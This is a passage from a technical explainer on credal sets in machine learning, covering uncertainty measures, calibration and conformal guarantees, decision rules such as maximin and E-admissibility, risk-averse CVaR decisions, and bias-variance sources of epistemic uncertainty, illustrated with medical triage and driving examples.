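With two labels, volume, the Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision all equal the length of the interval, so they disagree only when there are three labels or more. The Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision depend only on lower and upper probabilities, so they cannot distinguish the two bags of marbles whose credal sets were a kite and a line down its middle. They also give the convex hull of the three predictions the same score as the interval set, although the interval set has a larger area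 and a larger entropy difference.

### Measuring distance

*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* proposes measures that use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. These measures do not rely on subtracting one kind of uncertainty from another.

- Epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between any two members of the set.
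- Aleatoric uncertainty is, for a single distribution, its distance from the nearest corner. This equals one minus its largest probability, the error rate of someone who knows the distribution and always picks the likeliest label. For a credal set, it is the range of these values.
- Total uncertainty is one minus the largest lower probability of any label.

In our example, epistemic uncertainty is 0.15, aleatoric uncertainty ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 and total uncertainty is 0.5. For a coin known to be fair, the values are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. For a coin of unknown bias, epistemic uncertainty is 0.5, aleatoric uncertainty ranges from 0 to 0.5 and total uncertainty is 1. The range improves on the entropy scheme, under which that coin's aleatoric uncertainty would be zero.

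The paper proves that its epistemic measure, with this distance, is exactly half of maximum mean imprecision, which it criticises for using only lower and upper probabilities. The two measures therefore rank credal sets in the same order, and neither can distinguish the two bags of marbles. The new measure's advantage is that it is easier to compute. For the convex hull of ten networks' predictions, it is enough to compare the 45 pairs of predictions.

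The paper tested the measures by selective prediction, in which a classifier sets aside its most uncertain cases and answers the rest. Each measure's score is the classifier's average accuracy as the share set aside increases. On 59 tabular datasets with at most ten classes, the new epistemic measure scored 86.8 percent, the Hartley measure 87.1 and the entropy difference 79.5. The new measure took 0.004 seconds per dataset, while the other two took about nine seconds. Hüllermeier and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2022 on nine two-class datasets, where the measures obtained by subtraction did clearly worse than the others.

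However, the new aleatoric measure scored 89.2 percent on the same 59 datasets, higher than any of the epistemic measures. Many mistakes on familiar data occur because the case is ambiguous, so a score can do well at selective prediction by tracking randomness. A good result therefore doesn't show that a score measures ignorance.

### Sets against distributions

Experiments can't easily settle whether credal sets represent ignorance better than second-order distributions, because supporters of each usually train different networks. A February 2026 study by Wang and colleagues removed this difference by building equally weighted distributions and interval sets from the same predictions.

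They scored each representation with three measures. The credal set had the entropy difference, the Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision. The distribution had these three:

- Mutual information is the usual entropy score for an ensemble, introduced earlier.
- Label-wise variance adds up the variances of the labels' probabilities.
- The Wasserstein measure finds the central distribution that is closest to all the predictions together and records how far they lie from it.

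For the three networks in our example, these are 0.09 bits, 0.03 and an average distance of 0.13.

The predictions came from six families of models: two kinds of Bayesian network, ordinary deep ensembles, and three kinds of ensemble that need less computation. Wang and colleagues trained every model ten times in each setting. Six of the 14 benchmarks tested selective prediction, and the other eight tested detection of unfamiliar images. The table gives averages, in percent, for the eight main benchmarks. The first four rows show average accuracy as the share of images set aside increases, and the last four show AUROC for detection.

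| Benchmark | Mutual information | Label-wise variance | Wasserstein | Hartley | Entropy difference | Maximum mean imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, familiar scanners | 96.02 | 96.25 | 96.33 | 96.33 | 95.94 | 96.33 |
| Tissue, other scanners | 96.37 | 96.69 | 96.83 | 96.80 | 96.13 | 96.80 |
| Ships | 98.87 | 98.99 | 99.04 | 99.03 | 98.48 | 99.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.07 | 98.15 | 98.23 | 98.22 | 97.64 | 98.19 |
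| Ships against ships from other collections | 86.94 | 86.55 | 88.22 | 88.56 | 85.16 | 87.68 |
| Ships against corrupted images | 82.50 | 83.00 | 85.12 | 85.61 | 79.29 | 84.60 |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 76.57 | 76.94 | 81.74 | 83.03 | 77.97 | 80.38 |
| CIFAR-10 against clothing | 86.39 | 84.66 | 87.31 | 88.01 | 87.44 | 86.30 |

Neither representation was better overall. For selective prediction, the Wasserstein measure, which uses the distribution, ranked first on all six benchmarks according to statistical tests over the ten runs. But its average was at most 0.03 points above the Hartley measure's, so the difference hardly matters in practice. The models were already very accurate, and different measures tend to set aside much the same images.

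Detection produced larger differences. The Hartley measure, which uses the set, had the highest average on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, in which models trained on clothing images had to detect CIFAR-10 images, the entropy difference scored 93.06 and the Hartley measure 91.73. But detection benchmarks can mislead, because an unusual image may change a score for reasons that have little to do with ignorance of its label.

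The choice of measure mattered more than the choice between sets and distributions. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, the best set measure beat the best distribution measure by 1.3 points, but the best and worst measures for the same representation were about five points apart. A study that compares one set measure with one distribution measure can therefore favour either representation, depending on which measures it uses. This applies to earlier comparisons between credal methods and ordinary ensembles, many of which used mutual information for the ensemble.

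The study covers only interval sets and equally weighted distributions, so it doesn't show how a distribution with carefully chosen weights would perform. It also used at most ten classes, and the most successful set measure is the one that becomes impractical with many classes.

All these tests depend only on how the scores rank the images. Suppose we shrink every credal set to half its size around one of its members. The Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision then halve for every image, so the rankings and the results in the table stay the same. Yet the smaller sets may miss many true distributions that the original sets contained.

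### What can be tested with one label per case

*A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) defines a credal predictor as valid if its set contains the true conditional distribution for every input. The full triangle is always valid, so validity is informative only when the set is small. Checking validity directly requires the true distributions or many labels for each input, like the expert labels that Hofman and colleagues used for the mouse bone images, but most datasets have only one label per image.

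Calibration is a weaker property that we can test with such data. A single predictor f is calibrated if

P(Y = k | f(X) = s) = s_k

for every label k and every prediction s. Of all the scans for which it predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), for example, 70 percent must be benign, 20 percent malignant and 10 percent infections. Because this condition groups scans by their predictions, one label per scan is enough to test it.

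Jürgens and colleagues call a credal predictor calibrated if we can choose one member of each credal set so that the chosen predictions are calibrated. Valid sets always contain the true distribution, so we can choose it every time, and the true distributions are calibrated. A credal predictor that is not calibrated therefore can't be valid.

The reverse does not hold, because a credal predictor can be calibrated even if its sets never contain the true probability. Suppose half of all scans show a smooth edge and are always benign, while the other half show a rough edge and are always malignant. A predictor that gives each label a probability of one half for every scan is calibrated, since half of all scans are benign and half are malignant. A credal predictor that always returns the interval from 0.45 to 0.55 is then calibrated too, but the true probability for any given scan is either 0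 or 1.

### A test for calibration

*On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first test of this kind and found that deep ensembles are often not well calibrated. The test checks whether one fixed mixture of the networks is calibrated over all inputs. This is too strict in principle, because one network may be right about smooth growths and another about rough ones. The 2025 test lets the mixture vary with the input, and works as follows.

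1. Train an additional network, on separate data, to choose the mixture for each input. Its training rewards accurate probabilities as well as calibration, since many different mixtures may be calibrated.
2. Measure the calibration error of the mixed predictions on the test data.
3. Draw artificial labels from the mixed predictions, so that these predictions are calibrated by construction, and measure the error again. Repeat this 100 times to see how much error arises by chance.
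4. Reject calibration if the error with the real labels is larger than 95 percent of the errors with artificial labels.

Jürgens and colleagues first tried the test on artificial data, where they knew the true distributions. When the sets contained the truth, the test usually rejected them about as often as the chosen error rate allowed, though sometimes more often with two classes. The older test rejected them too rarely. Except when they used one unreliable measure of calibration error, both tests almost always detected with two classes that the truth was outside the set, even when it was very close to it.

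They then tested ten-member deep ensembles and two kinds of dropout network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A dropout network produces several different predictions by switching off random parts of itself. With two architectures and two measures of calibration error, this gave 24 tests, 12 for each dataset. Half of the 24 rejected calibration, eight on CIFAR-100 and four on CIFAR-10.

The two error measures often gave conflicting results. For one deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, the error based on Kullback–Leibler divergence was no larger than its value in any of the 100 artificial repetitions, while the error based on squared differences was larger than its value in all of them. Both errors should be zero exactly when the predictor is calibrated, so at least one of the estimates must be unreliable here. Calibration was also a poor indicator of accuracy. A dropout network that classified only 51 percent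 of CIFAR-10 images correctly passed both tests, and one with 90 percent accuracy failed both.

Jürgens and colleagues also tested the plain average of each group's predictions and got the same result as for the credal set in all 24 cases. Allowing any member of the set never let a group pass when its average had failed. The sets may have been too small or in the wrong place to contain a calibrated choice. But the additional network may also have missed a calibrated mixture, so a rejection is strong evidence against validity only if the search was good.

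### Sets with a guarantee

We can choose a credal set's size so that it will contain the truth in a known share of cases, instead of testing the set afterwards. Conformal prediction, a statistical method developed by Vladimir Vovk and others, does this for many kinds of prediction. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) applies it to credal sets, starting from cases that come with distributions over the labels instead of single labels.

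Suppose the hospital has trained a classifier and has 99 more scans with known label distributions that it did not use for training. It measures the distance between the predicted and the known distribution for each calibration scan and sorts the distances. For a guarantee of 90 percent, it takes the 90th smallest. In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, it takes the distance whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The credal set for a new scan contains every distribution within that distance of the prediction. If that distance is 0.25 in total variation and the prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the probability of A ranges from 0.45 to 0.95.

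The guarantee holds because, if the new scan comes from the same source as the calibration scans, its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the credal set contains the true distribution. This does not require a good classifier or a model class that contains the truth, although a bad classifier produces larger distances and larger sets.

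Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, each with 100 human judgements. They used 500 pairs for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits. Average coverage matched or exceeded the chosen level for all five ways of measuring how well a distribution fits a prediction. With relative likelihood and ensembles, nobody could know in advance what coverage the sets would have on this dataset.

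The guarantee holds on average over scans, not for each scan. A 90 percent guarantee allows the credal set to miss the true distribution on one scan in ten. If infections make up 5 percent of the cases, the sets could miss the true distribution for all of them. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, notes that no method can guarantee coverage for each input from a finite number of calibration cases without assumptions about the data. Colombo also bounds how unevenly the errors can fall. One of these bounds uses Markov's inequality, which implies that if 10 percent of predictions fail overall, at most 20 percent of inputs can have a failure rate of one half or more.

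With a fixed distance, all the sets also have the same size, except where the edges of the triangle cut them off, so their size can't show that one scan is less familiar than another. Javanmardi and colleagues also tried a version in which the classifier predicts a Dirichlet distribution and the set contains the distributions with a high enough relative likelihood. These sets can vary in size, but the classifier has to learn from the label distributions how much they should vary.

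### Why single labels are not enough

The true label distributions are rarely known. A hospital can ask several radiologists to label each scan, but their vote shares only approximate the distribution of expert opinion, and the guarantee then applies to the vote shares. If the hospital can bound how much the error in these shares changes the distances, it can widen the sets enough to recover a guarantee for the true distributions. Javanmardi and colleagues admit that choosing a useful bound is difficult.

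In simulations, they replaced the true distributions with ones estimated from 100, 10, 5 or 1 random labels per case. The sets still contained the true distributions about as often as intended in almost all settings, but the sets grew as the number of labels fell, because a distribution estimated from few labels can be far from the prediction. For example, if the prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the only label is malignant, the recorded distribution is the corner (0, 1, 0), at a distance of 0.8 from the prediction. With that distance as the threshold, the credal set around this prediction would cover 99 percent of the triangle, so it would almost certainly contain the truth but be nearly useless.

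According to Javanmardi and colleagues, Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman proved in 2022 and 2023 that, without strong prior assumptions, a network cannot be trained on single labels to predict its own epistemic uncertainty as a second-order distribution. Training minimises a loss, a number that compares the prediction with the recorded label, and no loss of this kind leads a network to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

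In the example of the two coins, certainty that a coin is fair and equal weight on every bias lead to the same average prediction, so a loss that depends only on that average can't distinguish them. We could compute the loss for each candidate distribution and average the results over the second-order distribution. But putting all the weight on the candidate with the lowest expected loss minimizes this average, which removes the epistemic uncertainty however little data there is. Adding a penalty for overconfidence prevents this, but the strength of the penalty determines how much uncertainty remains.

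Repeated labels carry the missing information. Two tosses of the fair coin both land heads with probability 1/4, but the probability is 1/3 for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Javanmardi and colleagues say that the situation is less clear for credal sets. The simplest losses fail for them as well. If we judge a set by its best member, the full triangle always scores best, because enlarging a set never makes its best member worse. A single distribution scores best if we use the worst member instead. Most of the credal methods above avoid the problem by basing the size of the set on something other than a loss, such as a list of priors, the variation between training runs or a likelihood threshold. Somebody has to choose these, and we cannot tell from the labels alone whether the choice was right.

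Two recent proposals replace the label distributions with something easier to obtain. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) builds a credal set around a small model's prediction and calibrates the set's radius by comparing that model with a large one on unlabelled data. The comparison treats the large model's errors as correct, so the sets can be no more trustworthy than the large model.

*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau and Zargarbashi, 2026) starts from ordinary conformal prediction, which needs only single labels and returns a list of labels such as "benign or malignant". At a level of 90 percent, the list contains the patient's actual label nine times out of ten. The credal set consists of the distributions that are compatible with the lists at all levels, so if the list at 90 percent is "benign or malignant", each distribution in the set gives "benign or malignant" a probability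 of at least 0.9. Several measures of these sets take little time to compute and often rank cases better than the length of the list does. But the guarantee for the lists is again an average over patients, so the true distribution for one particular scan may give "benign or malignant" a probability much lower than 0.9. The paper also proves that when the prediction is a number, several common conformal methods give every input a credal set with the same uncertainty score, so the score can't identify the doubtful cases.

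### Labels missing from the test data

Tests of validity and calibration, like conformal guarantees, assume that every relevant label appears in the data. Suppose again that some patients have the unlisted disease D. If the hospital recorded these patients as malignant, then "malignant" counts as the correct label for their scans. A narrow credal set close to the corner for B would therefore count as valid, and a conformal guarantee would hold for the recorded labels. If D appears only after calibration, the new patients no longer come from the same source as the calibration scans, so the guarantee no longer applies, and the method gives no warning of this.

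Now suppose that specialists recognise D and relabel the 99 calibration scans, but the classifier still has outputs only for A, B and C. It gives D a probability of zero, so its prediction for each patient with D is at the largest possible distance, 1, from the correct distribution. If ten or more of the scans show D, the 90th smallest distance is 1, and every credal set expands to include all distributions over the four labels. If nine or fewer do, the threshold comes from the other patients and is normally below 1. The 90 percent guarantee still holds in that case, even though the sets miss the true distribution for every patient with D.

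## Choosing a prediction or an action from a credal set

Even a credal set that contains the true distribution may not determine what a doctor should do, because different actions may be best under different distributions in the set. The doctor then needs a decision rule. Some rules always pick one action, while others only exclude actions that cannot be justified.

### Discharge or treat

Suppose the doctor in our running example can either discharge the patient or start treatment. The table gives the loss from each action, where a higher number means a worse result.

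| | Benign (A) | Malignant (B) | Infection (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Treat | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The intervals are again [0.5, 0.7] for A, [0.1, 0.4] for B and [0.1, 0.3] for C. "Benign" is the most probable label under every distribution in this credal set, so naming the likeliest label would be easy. The choice of action is harder because missing a tumour costs more than treating a benign growth. The expected losses are:

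| Distribution | Discharge | Treat |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average of the three | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Worst in the credal set | 2.7 | 2.4 |

The simplest rule is to average the predictions and choose the action with the lowest expected loss, which is discharge. This is quick and always gives an answer, and no rule does better if the average is the true distribution. But it ignores how much the predictions disagree. Nguyen's lecture slides, *Uncertainty reasoning and machine learning*, give the example of 100 networks, half of which predict (0.6, 0.4, 0) and half (0, 0.4, 0.6). The average is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), so the classifier picks the middle label, although every network gives another label a higher probability.

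The maximin rule chooses the action whose worst expected loss over the credal set is smallest. Here it chooses treatment, whose worst expected loss is 2.4, compared with 2.7 for discharge. If the credal set is valid, the doctor can be sure that the expected loss of treatment is at most 2.4. However, the rule chooses treatment only because the set includes the network that gives B a probability of 0.4. Credal ensembling that discards one third of the networks would remove that network, and discharge would then have a lower expected loss than treatment under every remaining distribution.

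### Keeping every defensible option

An option is E-admissible if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one distribution in the credal set. Levi favoured this rule. Discharge is best under (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and treatment under (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so both are E-admissible.

Maximality, which Walley favoured, compares options in pairs and excludes one only if another has a lower expected loss under every distribution. The naive credal classifier uses this rule to discard dominated labels. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, points out that maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two options. Maximality therefore also allows both discharge and treatment.

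The rules can disagree when there are three options. Suppose the doctor can also keep the patient in for observation, which has a loss of 2.3 whatever the condition is. Under every distribution in the set, either discharge or treatment has an expected loss below 2.2, so observation is never the best option and is not E-admissible. But it is maximal, because the expected loss can reach 2.7 for discharge and 2.4 for treatment, so neither is better than observation under every distribution. The maximin rule picks observation, because its worst-case expected loss is the lowest of the three.

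Troffaes uses an example with the same structure to argue for E-admissibility. If the doctor discharges the patient with probability ¼ and treats with probability ¾, the expected loss is at most 2.175 under every distribution in the set, so this lottery always beats observation. The argument is less persuasive if the doctor is unwilling to leave treatment to chance. If lotteries are allowed, maximality and E-admissibility agree for closed credal sets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that when the set is not closed, comparing options in pairs can still fail to identify the best ones.

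A still more permissive rule, interval dominance, excludes an option only if its highest expected gain is below the lowest expected gain of some other option. Troffaes considers bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. One bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. Another pays 4.1 on heads but loses 0.3 on tails, so its expected gain is lower at every probability in that range. Interval dominance keeps both because their ranges of expected gain overlap. It is faster than maximality, needing 20 minimisations or maximisations over the credal set for ten options instead of 90, so it can serve as a first filter.

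Under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance, shrinking the credal set can shorten the list of permitted options but never lengthen it. The length of the list therefore gives the doctor some indication of how far the evidence narrows the choice. The maximin rule usually returns a single action even in complete ignorance, so the number of actions it returns gives no such indication.

### The charge of excessive caution

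One complaint is that rules which permit several options leave people unable to act. If a coin's bias is unknown, a bet on heads and a bet on tails both have an expected value anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither is better under every distribution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jon Williamson considers this paralysis a flaw in credal sets. The encyclopedia's response is that representing such cases is one of the reasons for using credal sets. That is a good answer when a doctor can order another test, but an automatic system has to act. It could apply the maximin rule to the E-admissible options, which in our medical example leads to treatment.

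Adam Elga raised a harder problem about decisions made one after another. Someone offers you two bets on the coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The expected value of each bet alone ranges from −10 to 15, so E-admissibility permits you to refuse it, and the maximin rule requires you to. But accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga concluded that credal sets are a bad model of belief, because no decision rule for them could forbid refusing both bets. Others found a rule that does forbid it, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that a rule may reasonably permit the refusal, and that the stricter rule has odd consequences in other cases. If you evaluate the two bets as a package, the maximin rule requires you to accept both. A hospital that applies the rule to each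 patient separately may therefore do worse than one that considers its policy as a whole.

Another objection to the maximin rule is that it is too pessimistic. Its defenders can reply that it judges each action by its expected loss under the worst plausible distribution, not by its worst possible outcome. Discharge could lead to a loss of 6, but the rule counts an expected loss of only 2.7, and this falls as evidence shrinks the set. The reply is weaker when the set is too wide. With sets as wide as those that achieved high coverage on ChaosNLI, the worst expected loss is often close to the worst possible loss.

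The maximin rule reproduces the common choices in Ellsberg's marble puzzle, since the preferred bets have lower probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, while the others have 0 and 0.3. Whether those choices are rational is disputed. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people choose this way out of habit, because in real life someone who offers a bet may be able to influence the odds. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that existing theories of ambiguity aversion do not show the choices to be rational. He argues that people facing unknown probabilities should aim for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity for its own sake, and that a robust choice may legitimately depend on which other options are available. This also seems the better defence of caution in medicine, where the reason to treat a patient is that discharge could go badly, not that its probabilities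 are unknown.

### Returning several labels, or none

A classifier can also return a list such as "benign or malignant" and leave the choice to a person. To compare such a classifier with an ordinary one, we need a score for a correct but imprecise answer. Dividing the credit equally gives a correct pair of labels a score of 0.5. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) questions this with the example of two doctors. One guesses at random between two conditions, and the other always names both. Both average 0.5, but the second doctor's score never varies, so a risk-averse hospital would prefer that doctor. The paper therefore gives a correct pair a score between 0.65 and 0.8.

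Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, propose asking the user. They give a wrong answer a score of 0 and a correct list of n labels a score of

(θ + (1 − θ)/n) / n,

where θ is between 1 and 3. A correct single label always scores 1, while a correct pair scores 0.5 when θ is 1 and 1 when θ is 3. To find the user's θ, the procedure shows the results of two classifiers on a few cases. One might give the correct single label in 80 percent of cases. The other might give it in 65 percent and a correct pair in another 20 percent. The two are equally good if a pair is worth 0.75, so the user's preference shows whether its value is higher or lower. Each further comparison can halve the remaining range.

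For our scan, the answer can depend on how much a correct pair of labels is worth. Under the average prediction, "benign" has an expected score of 0.6, while "benign or malignant" scores 0.54 if a correct pair is worth 0.65 and 0.67 if it is worth 0.8. A classifier with a single distribution can therefore return several labels too, and it will do so for a case that is known to be ambiguous. Maximality returns several labels only when the distributions in the credal set disagree about which label is most probable, or when there is an exact tie. For our scan, it returns only "benign".

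Abstaining is a cruder version of the same idea. *Set-valued classification* (2021) treats an abstention as equivalent to a list with no labels or more than one. Abstaining loses information, since the list "benign or malignant" at least excludes an infection. The usual rule sets a penalty d for abstaining and withholds the answer if the probability of error is higher than d. Suppose the classifier only has to say whether a growth is benign, and d is 0.45. The average prediction has an error probability of 0.4, so an ordinary classifier would answer "benign". The credal set allows an error probability of up to 0.5, so a cautious credal classifier would abstain.

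*Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) distinguishes indecision from abstention. If the probability of a benign growth were known to be exactly 0.52, a classifier with this cost would abstain, but maximality would return "benign", because the probability is not in doubt. The paper suggests combining the two, which makes the classifier cautious about uncertainty in both the outcome and its probability.

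None of these answers covers an unlisted disease. Lopes de Souza and colleagues assume that the true label is always on the list, so their score can never count "benign, malignant or infection" as wrong, even though it would be wrong for a patient with D.

### Guarding against the worst losses

All the rules for choosing actions compare expected losses, so they allow a known risk of disaster if the average result is good enough. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* addresses this by combining the maximin rule with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst fraction τ of cases. Suppose 95 of 100 patients each lose 1 and the other five each lose 21. The average loss is 2, but the CVaR at τ = 0.1 is the average over the ten worst cases, which is 11.

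The same quantity can be calculated from a threshold v:

CVaR = the minimum over v of [v + (1/τ) × E(L − v)₊],

where L is the loss and (L − v)₊ is the amount by which it exceeds v, or zero if it does not. In the example, the best threshold is 1. The average excess over it is also 1, which gives 1 + 10 × 1 = 11.

The new rule applies maximin to the excess losses. For each action, it finds the largest expected excess under any distribution in the credal set, then chooses the action for which this is smallest. If v is 2, discharge has excess losses of 0, 4 and 1 under A, B and C, and treatment has 1, 0 and 0. The largest expected excess is 1.7 for discharge and 0.7 for treatment. Treatment is now better even under the average prediction, where its expected excess is 0.6 and that of discharge is 1.1, because the many patients who would lose nothing from discharge no longer offset the few who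 would lose a lot. The designer chooses one threshold for all patients by trying a range of values on separate labelled cases and keeping the one with the lowest estimated CVaR.

The likelihood threshold α sets how cautious the rule is about unknown probabilities, and τ sets how cautious it is about severe outcomes. With τ at 1, the rule becomes the ordinary maximin rule. With α at 1, the credal set shrinks to one estimate, and only the caution about severe outcomes remains. As α approaches zero, the set grows to fill the whole triangle, and the rule depends only on each action's worst outcome, whatever τ is.

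The rule can also choose a probability prediction. Log-loss, a common score for predictions, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the true distribution is (0.8, 0.2) and the threshold is 0.5, the best prediction is about (0.61, 0.39). With this prediction, the log-loss is 0.5 if the more likely label is correct, so raising that label's probability further brings no benefit and increases the loss if the other label is correct.

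### Tissue images and simulated patients

The paper tested the rule with CreWare, whose credal sets widen when there are few similar training cases. The networks trained on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of tissue, then classified images corrupted at five levels of severity. At every severity and every tested τ, CreWare's CVaR of the log-loss was no higher than that of the credal wrapper with the same decision rule, or of two methods that train networks to reduce their worst losses. Its average loss was slightly higher on mildly corrupted images but lower on badly corrupted ones.

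A low CVaR alone is weak evidence of a good classifier, because giving every label the same probability can achieve one. The method's average losses were lower than such uniform predictions would give. Log-loss also has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the result. When the paper used the Brier score, which never exceeds 2, the method's advantage did not grow as sharply with the corruption.

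In a simulation of emergency triage, patients were healthy, had flu or had sepsis, and the possible actions were to send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The penalty was 20 for sending a septic patient home and 8 for admitting a healthy person to intensive care. Some septic patients had unusual features, and only about six of these were in the training data. An ordinary network that minimised the expected penalty had a CVaR of 10.2 and an average penalty of 1.63. CreWare with the new rule lowered the CVaR to 6.7 and raised the average penalty to 1.97. Applying the rule to a single estimate or to the credal wrapper's sets also lowered the CVaR, but the average penalty was about three times as high because nearly every patient went to intensive care.

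With 30 unusual septic patients in the training data, the credal wrapper did slightly better than CreWare, with a CVaR of 6.36 against 6.49. CreWare's advantage was therefore greatest when evidence was scarce. It remained effective with no such patients in the training data, but sepsis itself was still on the list, and the designers had already set the cost of missing it.

### A road with hazards

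The driving task shows more directly how a credal set can protect against something that has never happened in the data. A car has to cross a small grid to reach a goal. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10 percent chance of a crash, so a drive on it has about a 27 percent chance of ending in a crash. A safe detour takes 26 steps. The reward is −1 for each step, −8 for a crash and +40 for reaching the goal. The short route therefore has an expected reward of 20.4, while the detour always gives a reward of 14.

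The programs that plan the route, called agents, do not know the crash probabilities. They have a fixed record of earlier visits, with 1,000 visits to each safe cell but between one and 50 to each hazard cell. The experiment compared three agents:

- One estimates each crash probability by the share of visits that ended in a crash, and maximises expected reward.
- One uses the same estimates but minimises the CVaR at τ = 0.1.
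- The credal agent applies the new rule to an interval for each crash probability, based on relative likelihood with α = 0.15.

Before any crash has been recorded, both agents that use point estimates estimate the crash probability as zero and take the short route. Minimising the CVaR doesn't help, because an estimate of zero leaves no bad outcomes to average. The credal agent's upper probability of a crash in a cell is 0.85 after one visit without a crash, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. It took the detour at every number of visits and never crashed.

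Both parts of the rule help keep the agent on the detour. The credal set keeps a crash plausible when there have been few visits. As visits accumulate, the interval narrows around the true probability, and the ordinary maximin rule would prefer the short route for its higher expected reward, but the focus on the worst losses keeps the agent on the detour. On a larger map, where the short route had a crash risk of about 13.5 percent, the credal agent was safe from the first visit, while the agent that minimised the CVaR of a point estimate became safe only after 167 visits to each hazard cell.

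The detour is safer but earns almost a third less on average. Choosing it also depends on having explored it well. Even after 1,000 visits without a crash, the upper probability of a crash in a safe cell is about 0.0019, which adds up to 4.6 percent over the detour. If the safe cells had been visited as rarely as the hazard cells, the detour could have looked worse than the short route.

The credal agent could avoid the first crash because its designers had listed "crash" as one of two possible outcomes for each cell, and assigned a loss to both, before anyone had recorded a crash. With no visits, the interval for the probability of a crash would have run from 0 to 1, and the data then narrowed it. The agent had no evidence of a crash, but it was not unaware of the possibility in Steele and Stefánsson's sense.

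The discharge calculation leaves out the unlisted disease D. Suppose that discharging a patient with D would lose 100. The calculated expected loss of discharge is still 6 times the probability of B plus 3 times that of C, so it cannot exceed 6 even if the credal set fills the whole triangle. The maximin rule chooses treatment, but it would do so even if treatment were the action that lost 100 under D. If D were added to the list, an upper probability of just 0.02 for it could add about 2 to the worst expected loss.

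## When the truth lies outside the model class

A credal set can miss the true distribution even when every disease is on the list. The hospital may have no model that correctly describes how the probabilities depend on the scan, or its training method may never find one. Most of the methods above infer uncertainty from differences between models, so an error that all the models share can produce a small credal set that excludes the true distribution. The race-car networks made this kind of error when they predicted straight paths where the cars turned.

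### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a network predicts how many millimetres a growth will gain in a year. Imagine training it over and over, each time on a new sample of patients and from new random starting weights. For one patient, the expected squared error over all these networks has three parts:

expected squared error = σ² + (f − f̄)² + Var(f̂).

Here σ² is the noise, the variance of actual growth among patients with the same scan. The true average growth is f, the prediction of one trained network is f̂, and the average of all such predictions is f̄. The middle term is the squared bias and the last is the variance of the predictions. If f is 10, f̄ is 7, the noise is 4 and the predictions have a variance of 1, the expected squared error is 4 + 9 + 1 = 14.

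The noise is aleatoric, while bias and variance both come from not knowing the truth. But comparing the trained networks shows only the variance, which is 1. The bias also inflates the noise estimate, because a network that estimates the noise learns it from its own errors. If a network predicts 7, its squared errors average 13 (4 from noise and 9 from bias), so its estimate of the noise variance will be 13. A doctor would conclude that growth is very hard to predict, when much of the error comes from the network's 3-millimetre bias.

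The same split works for classification. Suppose the true distribution for our scan is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and training could produce only the three networks from the earlier example. With log-loss in bits, the noise is the entropy of the true distribution, 1.16. The bias is 0.81, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to a central prediction of about (0.633, 0.213, 0.154). The variance is 0.09, the average divergence from that central prediction to the three networks' predictions. The usual entropy score for disagreement is also 0.09 bits, and the 0.81 bits of bias cannot be determined from the three predictions alone.

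### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use this decomposition to argue that the common methods measure only part of epistemic uncertainty. They distinguish five sources:

- Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best predictor in the model class, for example when the class allows only straight boundaries and the real one is curved.
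- Estimation bias is the gap between that best predictor and the average result of training. It arises because data are limited and because training uses regularisation, a group of techniques that stop a network from fitting its examples too closely.
- Data uncertainty is the variation that would result from training on a different sample of patients.
- Procedural uncertainty is the variation that results from random starting weights and the order of the examples.
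- Distributional uncertainty arises when new cases come from a different distribution than the training cases.

In the bias-variance decomposition, approximation error and estimation bias make up the bias, and data and procedural uncertainty make up the variance. Misspecification produces approximation error, but estimation bias can occur even when the model class contains the truth. Approximation error differs from what Hüllermeier and Waegeman call approximation uncertainty, which is doubt about which predictor in the class is best. The decomposition leaves out distributional uncertainty because it assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution.

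### A confident ensemble on a wavy curve

Jiménez and colleagues illustrate the problem with artificial data, so that the truth is known. The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the output is

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise,

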